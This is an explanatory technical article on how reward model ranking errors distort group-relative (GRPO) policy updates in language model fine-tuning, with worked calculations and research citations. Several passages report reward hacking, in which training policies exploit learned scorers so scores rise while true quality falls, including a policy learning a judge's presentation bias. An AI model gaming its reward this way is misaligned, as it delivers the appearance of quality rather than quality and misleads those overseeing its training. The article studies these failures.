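# How reward model ranking errors affect group-relative policy updates in language model fine-tuning

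## Background: how scores within a group become a training signal

Reinforcement learning is a common way to fine-tune a large language model after it has learned to write from a large body of text. The model answers a prompt, a scorer gives the answer a number, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. The policy learns only from its own attempts and their scores, with no correct answer to copy, so errors in the scores directly affect how its weights change.

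A program can score some answers by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. For responses that a program can't check this way, such as advice or a short story, developers use a reward model. This is a second model, usually also a language model, that scores or compares responses in place of a human judge. Group-relative training methods sample several responses to the same prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average. Reward models make mistakes, and when one ranks the responses in a group wrongly, the update can favour the worse ones.

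### One step of GRPO

The best-known group-relative method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It simplifies an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains an extra network, the value model, to predict a response's score. PPO reinforces a response according to how far its score exceeds this prediction. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds substantially to the memory and computation needed for training. It is also difficult to train because the reward model usually scores only the last token (a word or piece of a word) of a response, while the value model has to be accurate at every token. GRPO removes the value model and replaces its prediction with a baseline equal to the average score of several responses to the same prompt.

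A step begins with a batch of prompts. For each prompt the policy writes G responses, which form the group. DeepSeekMath set G at 64. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 16 responses to each of 32 questions per step, and the GRPO baseline in *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) has only 4. A scorer gives each response a number r, and the algorithm converts these numbers into advantages, which say how strongly to reinforce or suppress each response:

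A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Take four responses with scores 4, 3, 2 and 1. Their mean is 2.5 and their standard deviation 1.118.

| Response | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1.5 | 1.34 |
| B | 3 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| C | 2 | −0.5 | −0.45 |
| D | 1 | −1.5 | −1.34 |

The update raises the probability of A and B and lowers that of C and D. Advantages in a group always sum to zero, so reinforcing one response always means suppressing another.

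Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, specify the population standard deviation, which divides the summed squared deviations by G, and the figures above follow it. Dividing by G − 1, as some software does, would give 1.16 and 0.39 instead of 1.34 and 0.45. The two versions differ by only about 3% for a group of 16. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, group size and the diversity of the scores among the factors that affect the estimate.

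Vojnovic and Yun point out that adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. Scores of 104, 103, 102 and 101 therefore produce the same table. Reflection used this property in developing its open-weight model, Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge that compares each response with a fixed reference response. Such judges can favour a response because of its position in the prompt, so Reflection kept the order of presentation the same for every response to a given prompt, which made the bias cancel within the group. A drawback of the property is that the best of four poor responses can earn the same 1.34 as the best of four excellent ones.

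The spacing between scores also affects the advantages. If A scores 10 and the others stay at 3, 2 and 1, the order is the same, but the mean rises to 4 and B's advantage turns negative, at −0.28. The exception is a group of two, where the advantages are +1 and −1 however close the scores are, unless they tie. When all the scores in a group tie, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Vojnovic and Yun define the result as zero, while *OR Else* adds a small constant to the denominator. Either way, every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from that group's scores.

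Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts whose scores hardly vary, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. Suppose a correct response scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If one response in sixteen is correct, its advantage is 3.87; if eight are correct, each correct response has an advantage of 1. A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which yields the third column of the table. According to the textbook, the drawback is that a rare correct answer to a hard question counts for less, though it may be valuable to learn from.

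Every token of a response then receives that response's advantage. For each token the algorithm computes a ratio ρ, the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. Averaged over tokens and responses, it maximises

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − β·KL

The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, raising the ratio for response A above 1.2 or lowering the ratio for response D below 0.8 does not increase the objective further. Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy, but the sign of the advantage sets the direction, so clipping does not correct a wrong sign. *DeepSeek-R1* reports an ε of 10 in its first stage and warns that a low value can cut off the gradient for many tokens. In *DeepSeekMath*, the policy made a single update per batch, so ρ equaled 1 and clipping had no effect.

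The last term is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. Its weight β was 0.04 in DeepSeekMath and 0.001 in DeepSeek-R1. GRPO puts this penalty in the loss, rather than subtracting it from the reward as PPO commonly does for language models, so the advantage depends only on the scorer's numbers. Some recent recipes omit the penalty. *AgentMath* (2025) does so to encourage exploration, following DAPO, an earlier GRPO variant.

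### From checkable answers to learned scores

GRPO was first used on about 144,000 mathematics questions whose final answers a rule can check. DeepSeek trained a reward model to score the responses, and the rule supplied the labels for training that model. Later accounts sometimes omit this step and describe the original rewards as plain zeros and ones, as *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) does in a footnote. *DeepSeekMath* presents comparison within a group as a good match for reward models, which usually learn from comparisons between answers to the same question.

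For the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek switched entirely to rules that rewarded correct answers and correct formatting. It had observed that policies exploit neural reward models during large-scale training. This is reward hacking, in which the score rises without a matching rise in quality. No rule could grade general requests, so the final reinforcement learning stage included learned models of helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, because DeepSeek found that longer training on the preference reward could lead to hacking.

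Other groups extended GRPO to more open-ended tasks. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) argued that the method can learn from any scalar score, including a graded measure of quality, and applied it to long free-form answers with a learned scorer called PrefBERT. In February 2026, Choi and colleagues still described GRPO with external reward models as less explored. By October, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, called GRPO and its variants a standard component of training pipelines. They wrote that checkable rewards are now the norm because they withstand much longer optimisation, but that models of human preference remain useful in tasks such as clinical counselling and creative writing, where neither a program nor a written list of criteria fully captures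 quality. One example came a month later, when Beam's developers used a learned judge as the main reward for GRPO on open-ended conversation.

### Kinds of scorer

GRPO needs one number per response, and the scorers now in use reach it by different routes.

The older design is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of a choice of next word. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that takes the prompt and response together as input and uses a linear layer to turn its final internal state into a score. Developers usually train such a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or a stronger model has marked the better one. The usual loss, called Bradley-Terry, fits the scores so that the difference between two responses' scores predicts which one was preferred. Baldo and colleagues trained their counselling reward model this way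 on the judgments of clinical psychologists.

A scalar model can also learn from ratings of single responses. The safety model in *DeepSeek-R1*, for example, learned from responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

Generative judges write their verdict as text. In the GRPO baseline of *Rethinking Reward Supervision*, the open model Qwen3-14B receives the prompt, the response and a reference answer, and writes a grade from 1 to 10. The training code then rescales the grade to between 0 and 1. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes a "semi-scalar" design, which produces both a written critique and a separate numerical score.

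Some generative judges compare two responses and name the better one. Because this verdict applies to a pair, it must be converted into a reward for each response. In one method that Wang and colleagues describe, the judge compares each sampled response with a reference response from the same policy, and the reward is the probability that the judge assigns to preferring the sampled one. Beam's judge instead returns one of five levels, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured, and the levels map onto a scale from 0 to 1.

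A judge's prompt can also contain the whole group. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains such a judge for machine translation, which writes a comparison of all the candidates, then a ranking, then scores that must agree with the ranking. In *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), the judge receives several candidates and a rubric (a list of criteria) and only picks a fixed number of winners.

### Two meanings of "pointwise"

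Papers on these scorers use the word "pointwise" inconsistently, sometimes for how a scorer is trained and sometimes for how it is used. DeepSeek calls its safety model "point-wise" because it was trained on labels for single responses, whereas its helpfulness model was trained with a pairwise loss. Yang and colleagues call a scorer pointwise if it evaluates each response independently of the others, and they include a Bradley-Terry model in this category even though its training data consists entirely of pairs.

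Liu and colleagues use the second meaning more broadly. They call a scorer pointwise if it gives each response its own score, even when it takes several responses as input at once. Yang and colleagues would class that latter case as group evaluation.

| Scorer | Learns from | In view when scoring | Why "pointwise" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety model, *DeepSeek-R1* | labels on single responses | one response | its training |
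| Bradley-Terry model, Yang and colleagues | preference pairs | one response | its use |
| DeepSeek-GRM, Liu and colleagues | sets of one or more responses with known rewards | one or several responses | one score per response |

A reader who sees the claim that "pointwise reward models rank badly" therefore has to find out whether "pointwise" refers to how the models are trained or how they score responses. "Independent scoring" is a safer name for scoring each response without seeing the others, and "joint scoring" for scoring the whole group together. Neither term implies anything about training. A Bradley-Terry model learns from pairs but scores each response independently. The same is true of the rubric-based judge in *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), which is rewarded during training for recovering which of two responses a human preferred, and then scores single responses to provide the GRPO reward.

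### Measuring the order within a group

Ranking consistency is how closely a reward model's ranking of the responses in a group matches their ranking by true quality. Suppose a group has four responses, whose true order from best to worst is A, B, C, D. These form six pairs. A ranking inversion is a pair that the reward model puts in the wrong order, and pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs it puts in the right order. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs.

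| Reward model's order | Inversions | Pairwise accuracy | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B, A, C, D | 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| B, C, A, D | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| D, C, B, A | 6 | 0.00 | −1.00 |

Without ties, tau equals twice the accuracy minus one, so the two measures carry the same information. A random order has an average accuracy of 0.5 and an average tau of 0.

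The equivalence does not hold when there are ties. Yang and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the predicted relation matches the true one, ties included, so a reward model that gives A and B the same score gets that pair wrong. Under this rule, their random baseline averages only about 40% across the benchmarks from outside their training data. How far an accuracy of 55% is above chance therefore depends on how ties are counted.

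All these measures presuppose a true order, which researchers can only estimate. They usually work with two scorers. The proxy reward is the reward model used in training, and the gold reward is a stronger scorer that researchers treat as the truth when they evaluate the result. The gold reward may come from another model, such as Gemini-2.5-Pro, which supplied the rankings for Yang and colleagues' held-out test set, or from a panel of people. For Beam, five annotators labelled each pair of responses, and the average of the three who agreed most became the reference. The *Beam Model Technical Report* records that annotators' preferences changed during development. Coverage of the request weighed most while the checkpoints were weak, and focus became more important as the checkpoints improved.

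Within a single run, the proxy score can keep rising while the gold score falls. Baldo and colleagues trained a counselling policy for 200 steps on the reward model's score alone and used MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations, as their estimate of true quality. The reward model's score rose steadily, while the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37.

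## What a ranking error does to one policy update

The decline in the counselling run built up over 200 updates, each based on many groups, but the effect of one update on one group is simple enough to work out by hand. The calculation explains why two reward models with the same pairwise accuracy can have opposite effects on a policy.

### A model with one logit per response

Suppose that a policy can give only G different responses to a prompt, and that the group contains each of them once. Every response i has its own adjustable number θ_i, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

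π_i = exp(θ_i) / (exp(θ_1) + … + exp(θ_G))

The logits start equal, so each response has probability 1/G. One update then adds a small multiple of each response's advantage to its logit:

new θ_i = θ_i + η·A_i

Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analyse the same model in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*. They study distillation, in which a small model learns from text that a larger one produces. In their version, a third model scores the small model's attempts for GRPO. They prove that the update changes the log-odds of any two responses i and j (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) by exactly η(A_i − A_j), where η is the step size.

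The effect on quality takes a few more lines. Let q_i be the true quality of response i. When the logits change by small amounts, the probability of response i changes by π_i times the difference between its own logit's change and the average change. Advantages sum to zero, so the average change is zero, and the probability of response i changes by about η·A_i/G. The mean true quality of the policy's responses therefore changes by

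ΔQ ≈ (η/G)·(A_1·q_1 + … + A_G·q_G)

This is η times the covariance between the advantages and the true qualities. The advantages are a shifted and rescaled copy of the proxy scores, with a standard deviation of 1, so the covariance equals a correlation times a spread:

ΔQ ≈ η · corr(r, q) · std(q)

The correlation is the Pearson coefficient between proxy scores and true qualities within the group. In this model, it is the only property of the reward model that affects the size of the gain. The standard deviation of true quality limits how much ranking errors can change the gain, so if all the responses are equally good, no ranking error can do harm. For true qualities of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the standard deviation is 1.118, so perfect scores and a step size of 0.1 raise mean quality from 2.5 by about 0.112. The exact softmax calculation gives the same figure to three decimal places.

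Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the scores, so its gain has an extra factor of std(r), and a reward model with widely spread scores produces faster learning. Under that formula, a proxy can even produce faster learning than the true reward for a while, if corr(r, q)·std(r) is greater than std(q). *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports this pattern in experiments with policy gradient methods, which include GRPO. The variance of a reward model's scores under the initial policy correlated strongly with the growth of both proxy and true reward, and some proxies beat direct training on the true reward in the first few epochs. With longer training on a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

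*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves a parallel result for a method that trains a policy to imitate its own successful attempts. When a proxy defines success, the gain relative to the true definition equals the correlation between proxy and true advantages, times a factor for how strongly each definition separates good actions from bad ones.

### What the model leaves out

A language model has no separate logit for each response. All its responses depend on the same weights, so reinforcing one of them changes the others. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) expresses the gradient as a sum over the group, in which each response's advantage multiplies ψ_i, the gradient of that response's log-probability. A small step in this direction changes the log-probability of response j in proportion to

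A_1(ψ_1·ψ_j) + … + A_G(ψ_G·ψ_j)

In the simple model, only A_j affects the result. In a language model, responses with similar text tend to have similar gradients, so a response with a slightly negative advantage can become more probable because it resembles one that the update strongly reinforces. Similar gradients can also change the probabilities of responses to other prompts.

The KL penalty is also missing. Its gradient doesn't depend on the scores and is zero when the policy and the reference model agree.

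Clipping matters only after the first gradient step of a batch. For later steps, Cui and colleagues show that wrong advantages distort the clipped objective by at most (1 + κ)/√G times the distance between the right and wrong advantage vectors, where 1 + κ is the largest probability ratio. For standardised advantages, that distance equals √(2G(1 − corr)), so this bound also depends on the scores only through a correlation. However, it is very loose. With an ε of 0.2 and four responses, the correlation must be about 0.99 or higher before the bound can guarantee that an update on wrong advantages improves the objective computed with the right ones.

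*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) also provides direct evidence against extrapolating from first-order estimates. It compares them with measured changes in an expert's reward while a policy trained on a proxy. The estimates were mostly too high, and they usually predicted improvement even when the expert's reward was falling. One possible reason is that problems such as incoherence, hallucination or excessive length can set in suddenly. The formula above is therefore better suited to comparing reward models on the same group than to forecasting a training run.

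### Five sets of scores

The table applies the formula to responses A, B, C and D, with true qualities 4, 3, 2 and 1. The last column gives the change in mean quality divided by the step size. With perfect scores, this value would be 1.12.

| Case | Proxy scores | Pairs in the right order | Advantages | Correlation | ΔQ/η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top two swapped | 3, 4, 2, 1 | 5 of 6 | 0.45, 1.34, −0.45, −1.34 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
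| Middle two swapped | 4, 2, 3, 1 | 5 of 6 | 1.34, −0.45, 0.45, −1.34 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Best placed last | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 3 of 6 | −1.34, 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 | −0.20 | −0.22 |
| One outlier | 10, 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 | 6 of 6 | 1.73, −0.55, −0.58, −0.60 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| All equal | 2, 2, 2, 2 | none, all tied | 0, 0, 0, 0 | undefined | 0 |

Swapping the top two responses, A and B, creates one inversion, as does swapping the middle two, B and C. When A and B change places, both stay above the mean, so the update still reinforces the two better responses and suppresses the two worse ones. B and C lie on opposite sides of the mean, so swapping them makes the update suppress B and reinforce C. Both are advantage-sign errors, in which an update reinforces a response whose true quality is below the group average or suppresses one whose true quality is above it.

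Even so, each swap loses 20% of the possible gain in mean quality. A and B differ by one point, as do B and C, and the proxy gives each pair a one-point difference in the opposite direction. Counting sign errors would overstate the middle swap's effect on mean quality.

When the reward model places the best response last, half the pairs are still in the right order. Kendall's tau is therefore zero, the average for a random ranking, but the update lowers mean quality. Writing the covariance as a sum over pairs shows why. Each pair contributes the product of its proxy score gap and its true quality gap, which is negative if the proxy orders the pair wrongly. The pairs A–B, A–C and A–D contribute −3, −4 and −3, and the correctly ordered pairs B–C, B–D and C–D contribute 1, 4 and 1, so the total is −4. Pairwise accuracy counts every pair equally, while the update gives more weight to pairs that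 are far apart in both score and quality.

This case also shows a limit of the small-step formula. If η exceeds about 0.61, whether through one large step or several small ones with the same advantages, mean quality ends up above its starting value. This happens because probability moves to B, whose quality of 3 is above the initial mean of 2.5. At η = 1 the mean is 2.59. By then the probability of B has grown from 25% to 61% and the probability of A, the best response, has shrunk to 4%, so a rising mean can hide the loss of the best responses.

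In the outlier case the order is perfect, but the high score gives B a negative advantage, and the gain is slightly smaller than with one inversion and well-spaced scores. A perfect order still guarantees that the first-order change is positive, because no pair makes a negative contribution. For these four qualities, the correlation can't fall below 0.77 if the order is right. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) makes the related point that reward errors can slow optimisation even when they leave the ranking of whole policies unchanged.

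A group with four equal scores contains no inversion, but it also provides no reward signal, so only the KL penalty, if there is one, acts on the policy. In machine translation, Yang and colleagues found that judges often gave the same top score to candidates of clearly different quality when they scored each one alone.

### Whether every inversion misleads the policy

Yang and colleagues justify their interest in ranking by stating that "any ranking inversion yields adversarial gradients that mislead policy optimization". Whether this is true depends on what "adversarial" means.

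Cui and colleagues prove in their model that the update fails to raise the odds of the best response against a competitor if the best response's advantage does not exceed the competitor's. The same argument applies to any inverted pair. For instance, swapping the top two scores lowers the log-odds of A against B by 0.89η, when perfect scores would have raised them by the same amount.

The statement is false if it means that the update reinforces a below-average response or suppresses an above-average one, since swapping the top two does neither. It is also false if it means that the policy gets worse on average, since both single swaps in the table keep 80% of the gain. For four evenly spaced qualities, the correlation stays above 0.25 after any single inversion, however the reward model spaces its scores.

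One inversion can still outweigh all the correctly ordered pairs in a group if the true gap is large. Suppose the true qualities of four responses are 10, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, and the reward model swaps the first two scores. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, but the correlation between score and true quality is −0.30, and the update lowers mean quality. The same 83% pairwise accuracy can therefore occur with a substantial gain in one group and a loss in another.

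### Groups of two

The statement holds without qualification for a group of two, where only the order of the two scores matters, as Vojnovic and Yun point out. The correlation within a pair can only be 1 or −1, so one inversion reverses the whole update. Mean quality rises by η times half the true gap when the order is right and falls by the same amount when it is wrong.

If a reward model orders a pair of responses correctly with probability p, the expected change is (2p − 1) times the gain from perfect scores. At 75% accuracy the update keeps half the gain, and at 50% it keeps none. This assumes that errors are equally likely however much the two responses differ in quality. Errors that occur mainly between responses of similar quality reduce the gain less, because the loss from an error is proportional to the difference in quality.

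Vojnovic and Yun also derive the expected value of GRPO's reward term without clipping. For groups of two, it is the probability that a response from the new policy scores higher than one from the old policy, minus the probability that it scores lower. As the group grows, the expected value approaches the increase in expected score divided by the standard deviation of the old policy's scores. Pairwise accuracy is therefore a natural measure of a reward model for groups of two, but in larger groups the spacing of its scores also matters.

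### Scores that barely differ

Suppose one group has scores of 10, 8, 8 and 6, and another has 8.01, 8.00, 8.00 and 7.99. The standard deviation is 1.41 in the first group and 0.0071 in the second. Subtracting the group mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives both groups the same advantages: 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If scoring the second group again lowered the top score by 0.02 and raised the bottom score by 0.02, the update would reverse.

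Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this problem "illusory advantage". They studied image generators. The reward models often gave nearly equal scores to similar images from the same prompt. During training, the scores kept rising while the images got worse: oversaturated under one reward model and unnaturally dark under another. The researchers traced the failure to dividing by the scores' small standard deviation, which puts a factor of 1/std(r) in the gradient.

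That factor can give the wrong impression of the update's size. The differences between scores shrink along with their standard deviation, so the mean square of GRPO's advantages is always 1 unless all scores tie. A nearly tied group therefore gets an update of ordinary size, based on differences that may be meaningless. A steady drift towards dark images also suggests random fluctuation less than it suggests a consistent preference in the scorer, which the division gave full weight.

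Cui and colleagues also show that all strict comparisons in a group keep their order if every score error is less than half the smallest nonzero gap between scores. For scores of 10, 8, 8 and 6, the three distinct levels stay in order if every error is below 1. In the nearly tied group, the limit is 0.005. Groups with little spread were fairly common in their baseline run of 1,500 steps. The standard deviation within a group was below 0.15 of the standard deviation over all scores at that step in about 8.5% of groups, and below 0.25 in about 15%.

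Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, put a lower bound on the resulting error. They model a score as a fixed value for each response plus random noise with variance σ², and write RV for the total variance of scores across responses to one prompt. If GRPO estimates its gradient from K responses and divides by √RV, the mean squared error of the estimate is at least

(1/K) · (σ²/RV) · E‖s‖²

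where s is the gradient of a response's log-probability and E‖s‖² is its average squared length. For a fixed amount of noise, the bound rises as the scores move closer together. It can't rise indefinitely, because RV includes the noise. The ratio σ²/RV is simply the share of the observed variance that comes from noise, and it is at most 1.

The same paper gives two bounds for advantages without the division. The length of the gradient that comes from the scores is at most √RV times a factor that depends on the policy, so it must shrink when scores cluster. The ratio of this gradient's length to its typical sampling error is at most √K·√RV/σ. Since RV is never below σ², this second bound never drops below √K, so it can't by itself show that the gradient estimate is mostly noise. Replacing RV with the variance of the scores before noise, which the same proof allows, gives a bound that falls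 to zero when the responses' scores before noise are equal.

Wang, Gui and colleagues sorted prompts into six equal groups by score variance. The gradient from the scores grew with the variance, but it remained substantial on prompts where the variance was close to zero and the scores carried almost no useful information.

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, would make the update for the nearly tied group 200 times smaller than the update for 10, 8, 8 and 6. This reduces the effect of noise, but also of small differences that are real. Neither formula can distinguish noise from real differences using the scores alone.

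### One extreme score

By contrast, a single very high or very low score makes the standard deviation so large that the other responses get nearly the same advantage. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) derive the limits in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*. As one score in a group of G grows without bound, its advantage approaches √(G − 1) and every other advantage approaches −1/√(G − 1). For four responses the limits are 1.73 and −0.58, and the advantages in the table's outlier case are close to these. For 16 responses the limits are 3.87 and −0.26.

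The limiting values also appear when a rule marks answers as right or wrong. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the advantage of a correct response as the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct responses. The only correct response in a group of G therefore has an advantage of √(G − 1). With graded scores, the outlier erases the reward model's distinctions between the other responses, but nothing is lost with only two possible scores because the wrong responses all have the same score.

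In the limit, the correlation depends only on the outlier. It equals the outlier's true quality minus the group's mean true quality, divided by std(q)·√(G − 1). If the very high score goes to A, B, C or D, the correlation is 0.77, 0.26, −0.26 or −0.77, however well the reward model ranked the other three. A very low score reverses these signs. For example, if a software fault records A's score as −100 while B, C and D keep scores of 3, 2 and 1, the update suppresses the best response and reinforces the other three almost equally.

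### Random errors and the sign of an advantage

If errors are random, we can calculate how often an advantage has the right sign. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* for language model judges that score travel plans for groups of people with conflicting wishes.

They assume that each observed score equals the true quality plus an error, r_j = q_j + ξ_j, and that the errors are independent and Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ². GRPO subtracts the group mean, so the difference that it uses is

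(q_j − mean(q)) + (ξ_j − mean(ξ))

The group's mean error includes 1/G of the response's own error, so the subtraction removes a little of the noise. The remaining error has variance (1 − 1/G)²σ² from the response itself and (G − 1)σ²/G² from the others, which add up to σ²(1 − 1/G). Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores can't change a sign. For a response whose true quality is a distance d from the mean, the probability of a correct sign is therefore

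Φ(d / (σ√(1 − 1/G)))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the variance of true quality within the group divided by σ². A response one standard deviation from the mean has d = std(q), which gives

P(correct sign) = Φ(√SNR / √(1 − 1/G))

The table gives results for groups of eight. It also covers a response half a standard deviation from the mean and gives the correlation between scores and true quality in a large group, √(SNR/(1 + SNR)).

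| SNR | Share of score variance due to noise | Correct sign, one standard deviation away | Correct sign, half a standard deviation away | Correlation in a large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

Zheng and colleagues call the formula optimistic because most responses lie less than one standard deviation from the mean, where signs flip more often. When noise and true quality have the same standard deviation, a response half a standard deviation from the mean has the wrong sign 30% of the time.

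Counting these sign errors overstates their harm, because the responses most likely to get the wrong sign are close to average in quality, and reinforcing or suppressing those changes mean quality least. Even at an SNR of 0.25, the expected change in quality is positive, and in a large group it is 45% of what perfect scores would produce. Random noise of this kind makes learning slower and less steady, and the update from any one group can still lower mean quality.

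Sampling more responses per group doesn't make the sign of each response's advantage more reliable. At an SNR of 1, a response one standard deviation from the group mean gets the correct sign with probability 0.92 in a group of two, 0.86 in a group of eight and 0.84 in a very large group. Larger groups still help, because each update averages the noise over more responses.

### Errors that do not average out

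The calculation no longer applies if the reward model makes the same mistake every time. In the case where the best response, A, came last, the scores were 1, 4, 3 and 2. These are the true qualities with four points taken off A, plus a constant that has no effect on the advantages. If the deduction was random, other groups will contain errors in other directions. But if the reward model always deducts points for something that A contains, such as an admission of uncertainty, every group with such a response pushes the policy in the same direction.

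The difference grows over a run. Wang, Gui and colleagues show that independent updates with a mean of zero produce a random walk, in which the expected squared distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps. After 100 updates of equal size, the typical distance is about 10 times the length of one update, compared with 100 times if all the updates point in the same direction.

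Having a judge score the same response repeatedly removes only part of the error. As Zheng and colleagues explain, averaging M independent calls divides the random variance by M, but the average converges on the score produced by the judge's typical weighting of the criteria, which may differ from the weighting the developer intended.

Scoring the same text repeatedly can also fail to reveal an error. Zheng and colleagues took 60 travel plans and made 55 variants of each, changing the presentation but not the content. With random sampling turned off, Gemini-3-Flash gave identical scores to identical inputs. Yet for one plan, changing the order in which the text discussed three travellers moved the plan's score from 3.5 to 5.5 out of 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave five orderings of the same sections scores from 3.5 to 8.3.

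Such errors may look random across a group if its responses happen to use different orders. But the policy controls the order, and an update reinforces whichever order scores higher. If the judge gives the same order higher scores across many prompts, the policy can learn to use that order without making better plans.

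## Training a reward model on comparisons or on ratings

A reward model's ranking errors depend partly on the labels it learns from. A comparison records which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator preferred, while a rating grades one response on a fixed scale. Either kind can train a model that scores each response independently, but they carry different information about which responses are better and by how much.

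### The Bradley-Terry loss

The usual loss for comparisons rests on a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers response a to response b:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r_a − r_b)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, training makes the observed preferences as probable as possible, so the loss for one pair is

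L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The last column of the table shows how fast the loss falls as the gap widens, which is 1 minus the predicted probability.

| Score gap, chosen minus rejected | Predicted probability | Loss | Pressure to widen the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
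| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Training on comparisons raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's, most strongly when the model has the pair in the wrong order. This effect never quite reaches zero, so if annotators always agree about some kind of pair, training keeps widening the gap between the two scores.

The comparison loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt. If the reward model adds 100 to every score for one prompt, neither the loss nor GRPO's advantages change. This constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so a score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another does not show which response is better. For the same reason, a single score is not the probability that a response is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step for uses that need such a probability.

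Multiplying the scores does change the loss. For example, doubling them turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2 and raises the predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.88. The loss therefore sets a scale for the scores. Dr. GRPO keeps this scale, but GRPO discards it, so doubling the scores leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged.

### When to trust the order and the gaps

The reward model gives each response one number, so its scores always put responses in a single order, apart from ties. But annotators' majority preferences can form a cycle, where most prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can represent a cycle. Even when a consistent true order exists, the scores can differ from it, because the labels contain mistakes and most of the responses the model scores never appeared in a comparison.

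Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modeling with the Bradley-Terry model's original use for players who meet repeatedly. In one chatbot arena, 130 language models took part in 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 each, which is enough to estimate a separate score for each model. A reward model's training set usually compares each response only once, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

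The reward model predicts scores from features of the text, so it can score responses that nobody has compared. However, errors also spread to responses with similar features. If annotators slightly favoured long answers, for example, the model may rank a long answer above a better short one in a group that no annotator saw.

Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, the scores of such a model converge to the true values up to an added constant. The proof assumes that each response has a fixed true value and that the differences between annotators' biases follow a logistic distribution. It also shows that the sizes of large gaps are the least reliable, because an error in a predicted probability p becomes an error about 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large in the score gap. An error of 0.01 shifts a gap near 0 by 0.04, but a gap near 4 by almost 0.6. A large gap is still likely to have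 the right sign, but large gaps have the most influence on the standard deviation that GRPO divides by.

A gap also measures how reliably annotators prefer one response, not how much better it is. Suppose two essays are identical except for one misspelled word. Nearly every annotator would choose the correct version, so minimizing the loss requires a large gap, even though the difference in quality is slight. GRPO would treat that gap as a large difference in quality.

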